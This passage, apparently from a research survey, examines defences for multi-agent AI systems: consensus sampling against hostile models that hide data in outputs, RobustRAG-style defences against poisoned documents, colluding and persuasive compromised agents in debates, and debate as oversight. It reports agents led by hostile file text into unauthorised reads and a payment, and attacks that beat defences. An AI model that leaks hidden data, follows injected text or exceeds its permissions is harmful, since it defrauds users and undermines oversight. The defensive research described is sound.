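Kalai and colleagues also tested consensus sampling on images, using Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources generated ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each of its images. Those images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

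The researchers make clear that the test was easy. The hostile source gave its own images a probability of one, which made them very easy to reject. Both ordinary sources used the same model, so they overlapped completely, which two separately developed models would not. Zero failures in 30 prompts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%.

The main obstacle to practical use is too little overlap between safe models. Two safe models can phrase a long report in so many ways that each assigns the other's text a tiny probability, so the system abstains almost every time. Overlap is much easier to achieve when the output is a decision, but an ordinary vote then works nearly as well. Suppose two safe models each approve a forged request 1% of the time and otherwise refer it to a person, while a hostile model always approves it. A majority vote among the three approves the forgery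 2.0% of the time. Consensus sampling with R = 4 approves it 1.9% of the time and abstains in another 6% of cases. The method is probably most useful for outputs between a long report and a simple decision, such as a chemical formula, where the possible answers are too many to list but safe models often agree.

The limit also applies to each request separately. A single response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hostile model's secret, which is 2.3 bits with R = 4. Each card number in the image test took up 67 bits, so 29 responses could in principle leak one. A company that runs an agent thousands of times a day would also need to limit the total leaked across responses.

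### Removing the option to abstain

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) describes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always returns an answer. The variant runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists the outputs that came closest to acceptance. It then adds up the n − s highest probabilities for each one, where n is the number of models, and returns the output with the largest total.

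The researchers compared the two methods in simulations, with probabilities based on small Qwen models. They counted an answer as safe if a safe model had produced it. The share from hostile models follows by subtraction:

| Method and attack | From a safe model | From a hostile model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hostile minority | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| New, hostile minority | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
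| Original, hostile models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| New, hostile models collude | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new method is far more useful to someone who needs an answer every time, but it returned about twice as many answers from hostile models. The original method would be safer for supplier payments, where a person can handle the cases in which the system abstains. It would be safer only because it abstains so often. When the hostile models colluded, they supplied 92% of the few answers it gave.

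The measure is rough because a hostile model can produce a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is designed to accept such answers if the other models might also have written them. The proof of the new method's guarantee also treats the chance that all R rounds fail as negligible. But in the simulations, the original method abstained in over 70% of cases, and those are exactly the cases in which the new method has to use its shortlist.

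### Attacks that work on every model

Neither voting nor consensus sampling helps if the same attack fools every model. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. Some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers, so an attacker may only have to write one.

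How far an attack carries over can vary a great deal with the subject. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, planted misleading documents among the search results for two sets of questions. They measured how often three models endorsed the planted claims:

| Questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 52% | 43% | 38% |
| General questions (NQ) | 38% | 4% | 6% |

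If the three models were fooled independently, a majority vote would endorse 41% of the planted scientific claims and 4% of the others. The vote would not clearly beat the most resistant model alone on either set, although a company may not know in advance which model that is. A rule that accepts a claim only if all three models endorse it would do better, accepting 8.5% and 0.1%. The real figures would probably be higher, because models share errors.

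Best-of-N sampling from a single model also returns unsafe outputs more often when the candidates are more alike, as Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*.

### Reading each document separately

Many agents search for documents and answer from what they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If a model reads ten documents in one context, a single poisoned document can change the whole answer. Drawing five samples does little to prevent this, because all five are generated from the same ten documents.

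The remedy is to separate the documents as well as the runs. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once from each document, or small group of documents, and the system then combines the answers. One poisoned document can therefore change only one of those answers.

For multiple-choice questions, this design can guarantee that some answers are safe from manipulation. Suppose an attacker can add one document to a set of ten, pushing out the lowest-ranked one and leaving nine honest documents. If the honest votes split 6–3, the attacker's vote cannot change the winner, but if they split 5–4, it can produce a tie. In general, the winning answer is certain to survive if its lead among the honest documents is larger than the number of poisoned ones. This holds whatever the poisoned documents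 contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Free-text answers are harder to combine. In one version of RobustRAG, a program counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords without seeing the documents again. In another, the system adds up each possible next token's probabilities across all documents and picks the next token from the totals.

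Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with older models, mainly Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, using ten search results per question, one of which an attacker could poison. Without an attack, the models answered 78–81% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer on 69–71% of questions whichever result was poisoned and whatever it said. For short written answers, accuracy without an attack was 53–71%, but the guarantee covered only 26–38% of questions. Two known kinds of attack succeeded 37–100% of the time against undefended models and at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG.

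With these guarantees, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later design with its own guarantees, criticises RobustRAG for the amount of computation it needs and the difficulty of combining its outputs. RobustRAG's guarantees weaken as the number of poisoned documents grows, and they disappear once half of the documents are poisoned.

A more basic problem is that some questions need several documents at once. In the bank case, the email contains the new account number, the supplier's record contains the usual address, and the policy requires a phone call. No single document shows that the request is suspicious. Putting documents in groups of three would let the model connect them, but then one poisoned document could control its group's answer. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts that one document can answer. One run could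 extract the sender's address from the email, another could extract the usual address from the supplier's record, and an ordinary program could compare the two. The forged email could then influence only the first run's answer.

### Later versions of the idea

Counting keywords discards much of what the documents contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the separate answers to decide which documents to trust. The model first answers from each document alone. A small classifier then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If sets tie in size, it picks the one with higher-ranked documents, since it is usually harder for an attacker to get a page to the top of the search results. The model then writes its final answer from the whole set, so it can still combine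 facts from several documents.

Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and the classifier is accurate enough, the chance of keeping a poisoned document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With eight honest documents, the classifier is accurate enough only if it wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The classifier they used gets about 9% of ordinary test items wrong and 30% of deliberately difficult ones, although those figures include other kinds of mistake. The proof also assumes that a poisoned document leads to an answer that contradicts the honest ones. That is reasonable if the attacker wants the system to recommend a different product, but a forged email may contradict nothing else in the supplier's file.

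*ShieldRAG* (November 2026) rewrites the question around each of the separate answers and searches for more evidence, so a false claim needs support from documents beyond the one that introduced it. The model that writes the final answer receives this evidence but not the candidate answers.

A sequential system can also resist manipulation if its stages pass very little text to one another. In Yu and colleagues' Cordon-MAS, only the first agent reads the documents. It reduces them to short factual claims, each labelled with its source. A second agent checks whether other documents support each claim, a third decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question, and a fourth writes the answer from those claims alone. Hostile wording in a document therefore never reaches the fourth agent directly.

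With DeepSeek-Chat, planted claims succeeded in 27.5% of cases with no defence, 16.8% with peer debate, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. Telling the model to watch for contradictions worked much less well, reducing the planted claims' success rate only from 34% to 24% on two of the five question sets. The model sometimes noted in its reasoning that the documents contradicted one another, then endorsed a planted claim anyway. Cheng and colleagues found the same weakness in revision, where models rejected a wrong draft but still copied from it.

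Cordon-MAS gains part of its safety by refusing to answer. It answered only 60% of questions when no document was poisoned, and it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system. The undefended system answered the other 47% incorrectly, so the refusals would be preferable for a payment check. The main weakness of all these designs is that they treat agreement between sources as evidence. When the attacker planted several documents that supported one another, their claims passed the second agent's check 70.3% of the time.

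### Compromised agents in a discussion

A compromised agent controls only its own answer in a vote, but in a discussion it can also try to change the other agents' answers. In September 2026, *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) tested this with five agents that answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own once. A separate model, the orchestrator, handed out the task, then read the revised answers and made the final decision. All six models were GPT-4o unless stated otherwise.

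When three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer, the final answer changed from right to wrong in 28.3% of cases, compared with 17.0% for two colluding agents and 14.8% for a single agent. When three compromised agents did not agree on a wrong answer, the rate was only 11.3%. A simple majority vote would have failed every time against three colluding agents. The orchestrator did better because it compared the evidence behind the answers. In one example, three agents with poisoned documents named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize, but the orchestrator chose the answer from the two agents with reliable sources.

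Newer models were much harder to mislead. With three of five agents colluding, the attack succeeded in 6.9% of cases with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. These percentages are based on few questions because they count only those the group answered correctly without an attack. The GPT-4o result is consistent with 15 successful attacks on 53 questions, and the GPT-6 Astra result with 2 on 61.

At most 3.3% of honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so most of the damage came from the orchestrator's decision. But an agent can lose confidence without switching. In one case, both honest agents began with the right answer, then described the evidence as inconclusive or ambiguous after reading the other agents' responses. The orchestrator accepted the wrong answer, citing the agreement of three agents.

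Relying on one model to weigh the evidence creates a single point of failure. When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator, the attack succeeded every time. Having an ordinary program count votes removes that weakness, but it also removes the protection against a colluding majority. If a company expects attackers to reach only a minority of its agents, the program is the safer choice.

### When discussion spreads an unauthorised action

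In the same experiments, groups did worse on actions than on answers. When the attacker poisoned the documents that agents searched, this misled a group about three quarters as often as a single agent. But on 56 office, travel and banking tasks with hostile text in a file or email, groups read or changed something without permission 1.2 to 3 times as often as a single agent, depending on the attacker's goal. Some of this increase is expected, because any of five agents can open a file it shouldn't.

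The rest of the increase can come from persuasion. In one banking task, for example, the user asked only for a change of address, but hostile text in the file led the agents to open an unrelated bill that contained a payment instruction. A single agent in the same situation read the bill but only changed the address. In a group of five, two agents at first recommended paying the bill. After one round of discussion all five did, including one that had said the task was only to update the address. The orchestrator then paid 98.70.

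Restricting write access to one process did not prevent the harm in this system. Only the orchestrator could make payments, but it acted on advice that the discussion had corrupted. A majority vote before the discussion would have gone three to two against the payment.

Many of the unauthorised actions in the study were less serious, such as the orchestrator saving its answer to a file when the user wanted only a reply. Extra rounds of discussion made little difference to any of the results. Newer models again did better. With three colluding agents, unauthorised actions occurred on 49% of questions with GPT-4o and 7% with GPT-6 Astra.

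### How much can one persuasive insider do?

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) found far more persuasion among honest agents. The study placed one hostile agent, trained to persuade, in a group with three honest ones. The honest agents used Qwen3.5-9B and answered difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds. Without an attack, they were right 69% of the time. With the hostile agent present, their accuracy fell to 25%, compared with 43% under the strongest earlier attack the researchers tested.

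These figures count only the honest agents' answers, not the insider's, so the entire loss of 44 percentage points came from what the honest agents read. If the agents had answered separately and a program had counted their votes, the insider would have had one vote in four and no influence on the other three.

The insider was also hard to detect. A model that read the whole transcript correctly named the insider in 13% of debates. It also named an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider, so it would be nearly useless for detecting one.

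The two studies tested very different conditions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The compromised agents in *MADBench* mostly asserted a wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues warn that better arguments might persuade more honest agents. The insider in the later study had practised on a simulation of the agents it would face, and had three rounds to influence them instead of one. Its targets were also small models, and one of the three had instructions that made it easy to influence. Honest agents rarely switched their answers in *MADBench*, which shows that they can resist simple pressure, but a company should not rely on that resistance against a capable attacker.

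Ju and colleagues found that three defences that filter or discount suspicious messages raised the honest agents' accuracy under attack from 25% to between 32% and 46%. Training the honest agents to keep answers they would have given without the insider raised it to 69%, and also protected them against an earlier attack that was not used in the training. However, the researchers did not retrain the insider against the improved agents, so an attacker who adapts might still succeed.

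The insider's effect also depended on how many agents could read its messages. In a separate game, the honest agents had to gather at one position on a line while the insider tried to keep them apart. The insider did the most damage when all of them could read its messages, less when only two could, and none when only one could.

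## Does discussion between agents improve on a vote?

Honest agents can mislead one another too. Peer debate combines the two patterns, with agents working in parallel within a round and revising sequentially between rounds. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the result. In the bank case, an agent that spots the wrong letter in the sender's address can warn the four that missed it, but they can also persuade it to drop its objection.

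Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this form of debate in 2023 and reported that it improved reasoning and factual accuracy. Several later studies also reported that it beat a majority vote.

### How much of the gain comes from the first vote?

The agents could always vote before they start to talk, so a fair test compares the final result with that first vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The average scores were:

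| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some of the others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote alone beat every form of discussion on average. For Qwen, however, the gap depends on a single test of 100 arithmetic questions, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Without that test, the two averages are almost equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points without arithmetic. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of discussion scored within a point of the vote on each of four tests.

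Choi and colleagues also suggest why some earlier results were more favourable to debate. When they used the method from Du's study to extract final answers from the agents' text, debate beat the vote on grade-school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore have come from the extraction method misreading correct answers.

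Other results that favour discussion don't compare it with a vote. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two agents exchanged feedback once, and both ended up more accurate than the same models alone in 19 of 21 settings. That is good evidence that a second opinion helps, but it doesn't show that discussion was necessary.

### Why reading other answers may change nothing on average

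Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. It picks its answer at random, using those shares as probabilities. For each answer it reads from another agent, it adds one to that answer's count.

Suppose an agent has S counts in total and believes in the right answer with probability p, so pS of its counts support that answer. It reads n answers. If the agents that wrote them are on average as likely to be right as it is, it expects np of the answers to be right. Its expected new belief is then

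(pS + pn)/(S + n) = p

For example, an agent with counts (2, 1) has two for the right answer and one for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It reads answers from three peers, each right with probability 2/3. On average, their answers add two counts to the right answer and one to the wrong one, which gives (4, 2), so its belief is still 2/3.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, since it can rise or fall in any round but the gambler can't expect a profit. In this model, discussion doesn't make the average agent more or less accurate, so any advantage over a single agent has to come from the vote.

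A vote after discussion can be less accurate than one before it. For three agents with counts (2, 1) that each read all three answers, including their own, the vote is right 74.1% of the time before discussion, 72.4% after one round, and 71.8% after two. Each agent is still right two times in three, but all three have updated on the same answers, so if most of the first answers are wrong, all three agents become more likely to be wrong together.

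Agreement also becomes less informative after discussion. Before discussion, the three agents are unanimous 33.3% of the time and right in 88.9% of those cases. After one round, they are unanimous 38.9% of the time but right in only 85.4% of those cases.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem requires an agent's peers to be, on average, as accurate as the agent itself. If an agent with counts (9, 1) reads the same three peers, its expected counts are (11, 2), and its belief in the right answer falls from 90% to 84.6%. If an agent starts with (1, 2), its belief rises from 33% to 50%. Discussion can therefore help weak agents while hurting strong ones. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of a mixed group can still be a martingale if every agent starts with the same total count and reads everyone's answers.

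The condition can also fail when agents read only their neighbours' answers, because one agent's neighbours may happen to have seen better answers than another agent's neighbours. It holds for an agent that reads only its own earlier answers, so under the model self-refinement is also neutral. In practice, revision often isn't neutral, because a reviser can correct many more answers than it spoils, or the reverse.

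The measurements only partly support the theorem. The Qwen agents' average accuracy was nearly flat on most tests from the first round of discussion to the fifth, but this comparison leaves out the effect of first reading one another's answers. On arithmetic, an agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time, while accuracy was 54.0% after the first exchange and 49.4% after the fifth. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 87.1% alone to 77.4% after one exchange. Some of this drop may come from badly formatted or cut-off answers, since replies were limited to 512 tokens, but no drop would be expected under a martingale. Accuracy on the medical questions hardly changed.

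The most important simplification is that these agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. A real agent might read that the sender's address is one letter off, check the supplier's record and change its decision even if all the others disagree.

### What can move a group towards the truth?

Choi and colleagues used an answer key to show how much discussion could improve. They made each agent keep the right answer once it had found it, while the others went on revising. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 82.9%, compared with 70.5% for ordinary discussion. Deployed systems don't have an answer key. When the researchers used the majority's answer instead, for instance by making agents keep an answer that matched it, scores rose to about 76%, which is still slightly below a plain vote.

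**Confidence.** Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. In the example with counts (2, 1), if right answers are the more confident ones and count double, expected belief rises from 66.7% to 73.6% in one round. If wrong answers are the more confident ones and count double, it falls to 59.2%. A convincing forgery could easily cause such a fall, because agents that it fools may be more confident than agents that have a vague doubt.

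Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to give honest confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use the scores of others. They also tested a way to start with more varied answers: draw ten samples and pick five that include as many different answers as possible. The averages below cover the eight scores reported for each model:

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
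|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no discussion | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Debate with both | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Varied answers, trained to combine them without confidence | 73.1% | 69.3% |

Both changes turned debate from slightly worse than a vote into slightly better. Training probably accounts for some of the gain, since models trained to combine answers without confidence scores also beat the vote by about a point.

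Selecting for varied first answers raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five agents started with the right answer, from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Discussion can't spread a correct answer that no agent has given, although an agent may still find one later. In ordinary debates, however, the number of different first answers was only weakly correlated with the gain from discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). The method also draws ten first answers instead of five, so a vote among all ten would be a fairer comparison.

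*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the belief model for private critique, which is what an agent works out for itself after reading the others. Suppose the agent with counts (2, 1), whose belief in the right answer is 66.7%, reads its three peers and then adds one more count from its own analysis. If that analysis favours the right answer 90% of the time, the expected belief rises to 4.9/7, or 70%. If it does so only half the time, the expected belief falls to 64.3%. Private critique therefore raises the expected belief only when the analysis is more reliable than the belief the agent already had.

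Even good criticism has diminishing returns in this model, because each new count is a smaller share of a growing total. The agents also read increasingly similar text, so their errors become more correlated and the final vote corrects fewer of them. Accuracy should therefore peak early, and it did on three of the four mathematics tests.

To improve this skill, Liu and colleagues had a model write several solutions to a problem, showed it two with different answers, and rewarded it for then reaching the correct answer. They compared it with a model trained only to solve problems alone. With Qwen3-8B, five agents and one round of discussion, the model trained to work alone scored 54.2% with a vote and 53.6% after discussion. The model trained on disagreements improved from 56.7% to 61.6%. Its gain was smaller with Qwen3-4B (54.2% to 57.7%) and Qwen2.5-3B (34.1% to 35.8%).

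This is a substantial improvement on the first vote, but the discussion also doubled the number of answers from five to ten. The same Qwen3-8B model reached 65.0% with a simple vote among 32 samples (four on one of the tests). That vote used more computation than the debate, so neither comparison shows which method is better with the same amount of computation.

**Using rare correct answers.** Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separated the ways in which discussion can change a vote's accuracy. The gain over the first vote is

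hR + nI − vL

Here h is the share of questions on which some agent has the right answer but loses the vote, and R is the share of those that discussion recovers. No agent is right at first on a share n of questions, and discussion solves a share I of those. The first vote is right on a share v, and discussion spoils a share L of those. The last two terms correspond to repaired and spoiled answers in a revision loop, while the first term is the benefit hoped for from debate in particular.

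Zhao and colleagues made their agents by adding small random changes to one model's weights, then selecting four versions that tended to succeed on different questions. In one test with Qwen3-4B and 300 questions, the first vote was right on 217, and at least one agent was right on 252. After five rounds of discussion, the vote was right on 229, and no agent was right on any of the other 71. Discussion therefore produced a net gain of 12 correct votes, but on at least 23 questions where an agent had been right at first, none was right at the end.

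Some of the benefit came from the discussion itself, not just from a better final step. When the researchers used the same model to judge the first answers without discussion, average accuracy across several tests rose from 76.1% to 76.5%, compared with 78.3% after two rounds of discussion. At least for Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, agents also responded to the quality of an argument, contrary to the assumption that they only count votes. When the researchers removed all stated answers, correct reasoning moved the agents further towards the right answer than equally long wrong reasoning did.

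### A theorem that favours debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can be more accurate than a fixed vote, the opposite of Choi and colleagues' conclusion. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compared the two proofs in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

In Hu's model, every answer reflects some underlying idea about the problem. An agent reads the answers and works out which idea best explains them, treating each answer as separate evidence. The proof that discussion improves on the first vote requires a "correct seed", meaning at least one first answer that fits the true idea better than any false one. If some further conditions also hold, the seed's influence grows over the rounds, and the final answer is more likely to be right than the first vote.

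Yoa and colleagues argue that both theorems can be true, but in different situations. If the agents are alike and treat all answers equally, discussion is neutral. If one answer contains evidence that others can recognise as better, discussion can correct the group. The dispute is therefore about how often real agents recognise such evidence. Hu also assumes that each agent has separate evidence, which is doubtful when the agents are samples of one model. If four agents make the same mistake because of their shared training, counting their answers as four pieces of evidence makes the mistake look far better supported than it is.

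The practical proposal from Yoa and colleagues is to talk only when it is likely to help. One leading agent answers alone. If the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest doubt, it consults one other agent at a time, starting with one that challenges the answer. Their estimate of the minimum gain in accuracy is

P(leader is uncertain) × ρ × δ

where ρ is the chance that a consulted agent supplies a correct seed, and δ is the improvement when it does. If the leader is uncertain on 20% of cases, ρ is 60% and δ is 25 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least three points. The proof assumes that consultation does no harm when no correct seed appears, which real discussions may not satisfy. The method reportedly costs about 1.3 times as much as a single answer. It would not help with a forgery that the leader approves confidently, because that case never reaches a second agent.

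### More agreement without more accuracy

Even when average accuracy stays flat, discussion can remove the warning that a split vote gives. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured this with seven models from different providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max. They judged whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which each read the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. These are the results for the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round:

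| | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Majority verdict correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and no judge dissented on any of them. A company that sent split votes to a person would have caught 16 errors before the discussion and none after it.

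On a yes-or-no question, a judge that disagrees with a wrong majority must be right, so each of the 16 split errors had at least one correct judge. Discussion corrected two wrong majorities and overturned none of the 267 right ones. But in at least 14 of the 16 split errors, every judge that had been right changed to the wrong verdict. In one example, a judge correctly found a bug but withdrew the finding because most reviewers considered the program correct.

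When judges changed their verdicts in the first round, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority view they had just read. Such changes usually make a judge more accurate because the majority is usually right, so a group can lose almost all its correct dissenters without its average score falling. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) similarly found that majority pressure suppressed independent correction in logic puzzles.

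However, most of the agreement did not require discussion. Shu repeated the second round under several conditions, with these results for 280 programs:

| What judges read before their second verdict | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with empty reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

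Unanimity started at 43.2% on these programs, so a second look alone produced about four fifths of the increase in unanimity. Asking each agent to review its own decision before a vote can therefore remove useful disagreement, even if the agents never communicate. Social influence mainly affected which way judges changed their verdicts. When judges read random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes still followed the random majority.

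The judges also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. On the same programs, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading what the other judges wrote, while GPT-4o-mini changed 24.1% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. A low rate is not always better, since a judge that never changes its verdict won't correct a wrong one, even when given a good argument.

Shu had to drop 309 of the 600 programs because at least one judge, usually Doubao, gave a reply that software could not parse. The judges had disagreed much more on the dropped programs, so the results mostly describe easier cases. The pattern persisted when Shu excluded Doubao's verdicts. It also appeared on a small set of mathematics problems, where one round of discussion raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and unanimous errors from one to seven.

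Human groups have a similar weakness. In the 1950s Solomon Asch showed that people may go along with a majority even when they can see that it is wrong, and Irving Janis later used the word "groupthink" for groups that settle on a shared view whether or not it is right. Zhu and colleagues took their two remedies from research on people. Groups that raise more varied positions tend to gain more from discussion, and joint decisions improve when people can tell one another how sure they are. People also show doubt through tone of voice and facial expression, but text agents have to state it. The comparison has limits, though, because Shu's judges became much more alike even when they had no group to conform to.

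An outside check is also more useful before discussion than after it. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests, which can change a seven-judge majority only when the vote is 4–3. Before discussion, this corrected the verdicts on two programs when the replaced judge was on the majority side, but it changed nothing afterwards. Shu also let the tests overrule the whole panel. When they could do so only on close votes, they corrected two errors and introduced none before discussion, but no close votes remained afterwards. Without that restriction, the tests changed three verdicts after discussion, and only one of those changes was right.

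A company that wants its agents to discuss supplier requests should therefore save their first decisions and make the phone call if any agent objected, even if all five later agree to approve. The person making the call can still use the discussion to learn why an agent objected.

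## Does a judge oversee better with a debate, a panel or many separate investigations?

When five agents disagree about a supplier's email, a person can settle the matter with one phone call, but other work is too large or difficult to check so easily. Suppose an agent reviews 40,000 supplier payments and reports that none was fraudulent. An auditor with one afternoon might check 200 of them. If only one payment is fraudulent, the auditor has a 0.5% chance of checking it. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, in which a person or a weaker model has to check work they could not have done themselves.

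### Judged debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, unlike in peer debate, where agents revise their answers and usually end with a vote. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

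In the payments review, one agent says that no payment was fraudulent. Its opponent names a payment to a firm registered at an employee's home address. The first agent replies that the employee declared the business, and the opponent answers that the declaration is dated a month after the payment. The auditor then needs to check only that date. The full case for or against the report is a huge tree of claims and objections, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both agents always pick their strongest move, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

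Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Let the judge be a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win with perfect play exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means she has some statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "some" or "every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a fast judge who only checks a proposed answer is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

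For example, Alice might claim that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million and give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this on that half, and after about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge then tests whether it is prime.

In a very simple first experiment, two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and Irving and colleagues point out that debate needs evidence that cannot be faked.

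### Does a critic help when the judge can see everything?

Early tests with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used the same kind of test with debaters trained against copies of themselves.

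Some of this benefit probably came from finding the right passage, because it shrank when the judge could read the story. That same year, a group led by Zachary Kenton tested weak judges on mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see all the information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the condition that separates success from failure. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic (the same model) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and nobody criticises it. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem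 itself, among the verdicts it got right:

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, visual puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, visual puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and 20B, code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
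| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

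Where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions, the most important error to avoid in a payment check, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. On the code problems, a second consultant did not work as a substitute for the critic.

However, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic. A company could have done about as well by accepting the critic's verdict. A judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to give their honest verdicts.

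### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with prior beliefs, about half of which were false. People chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

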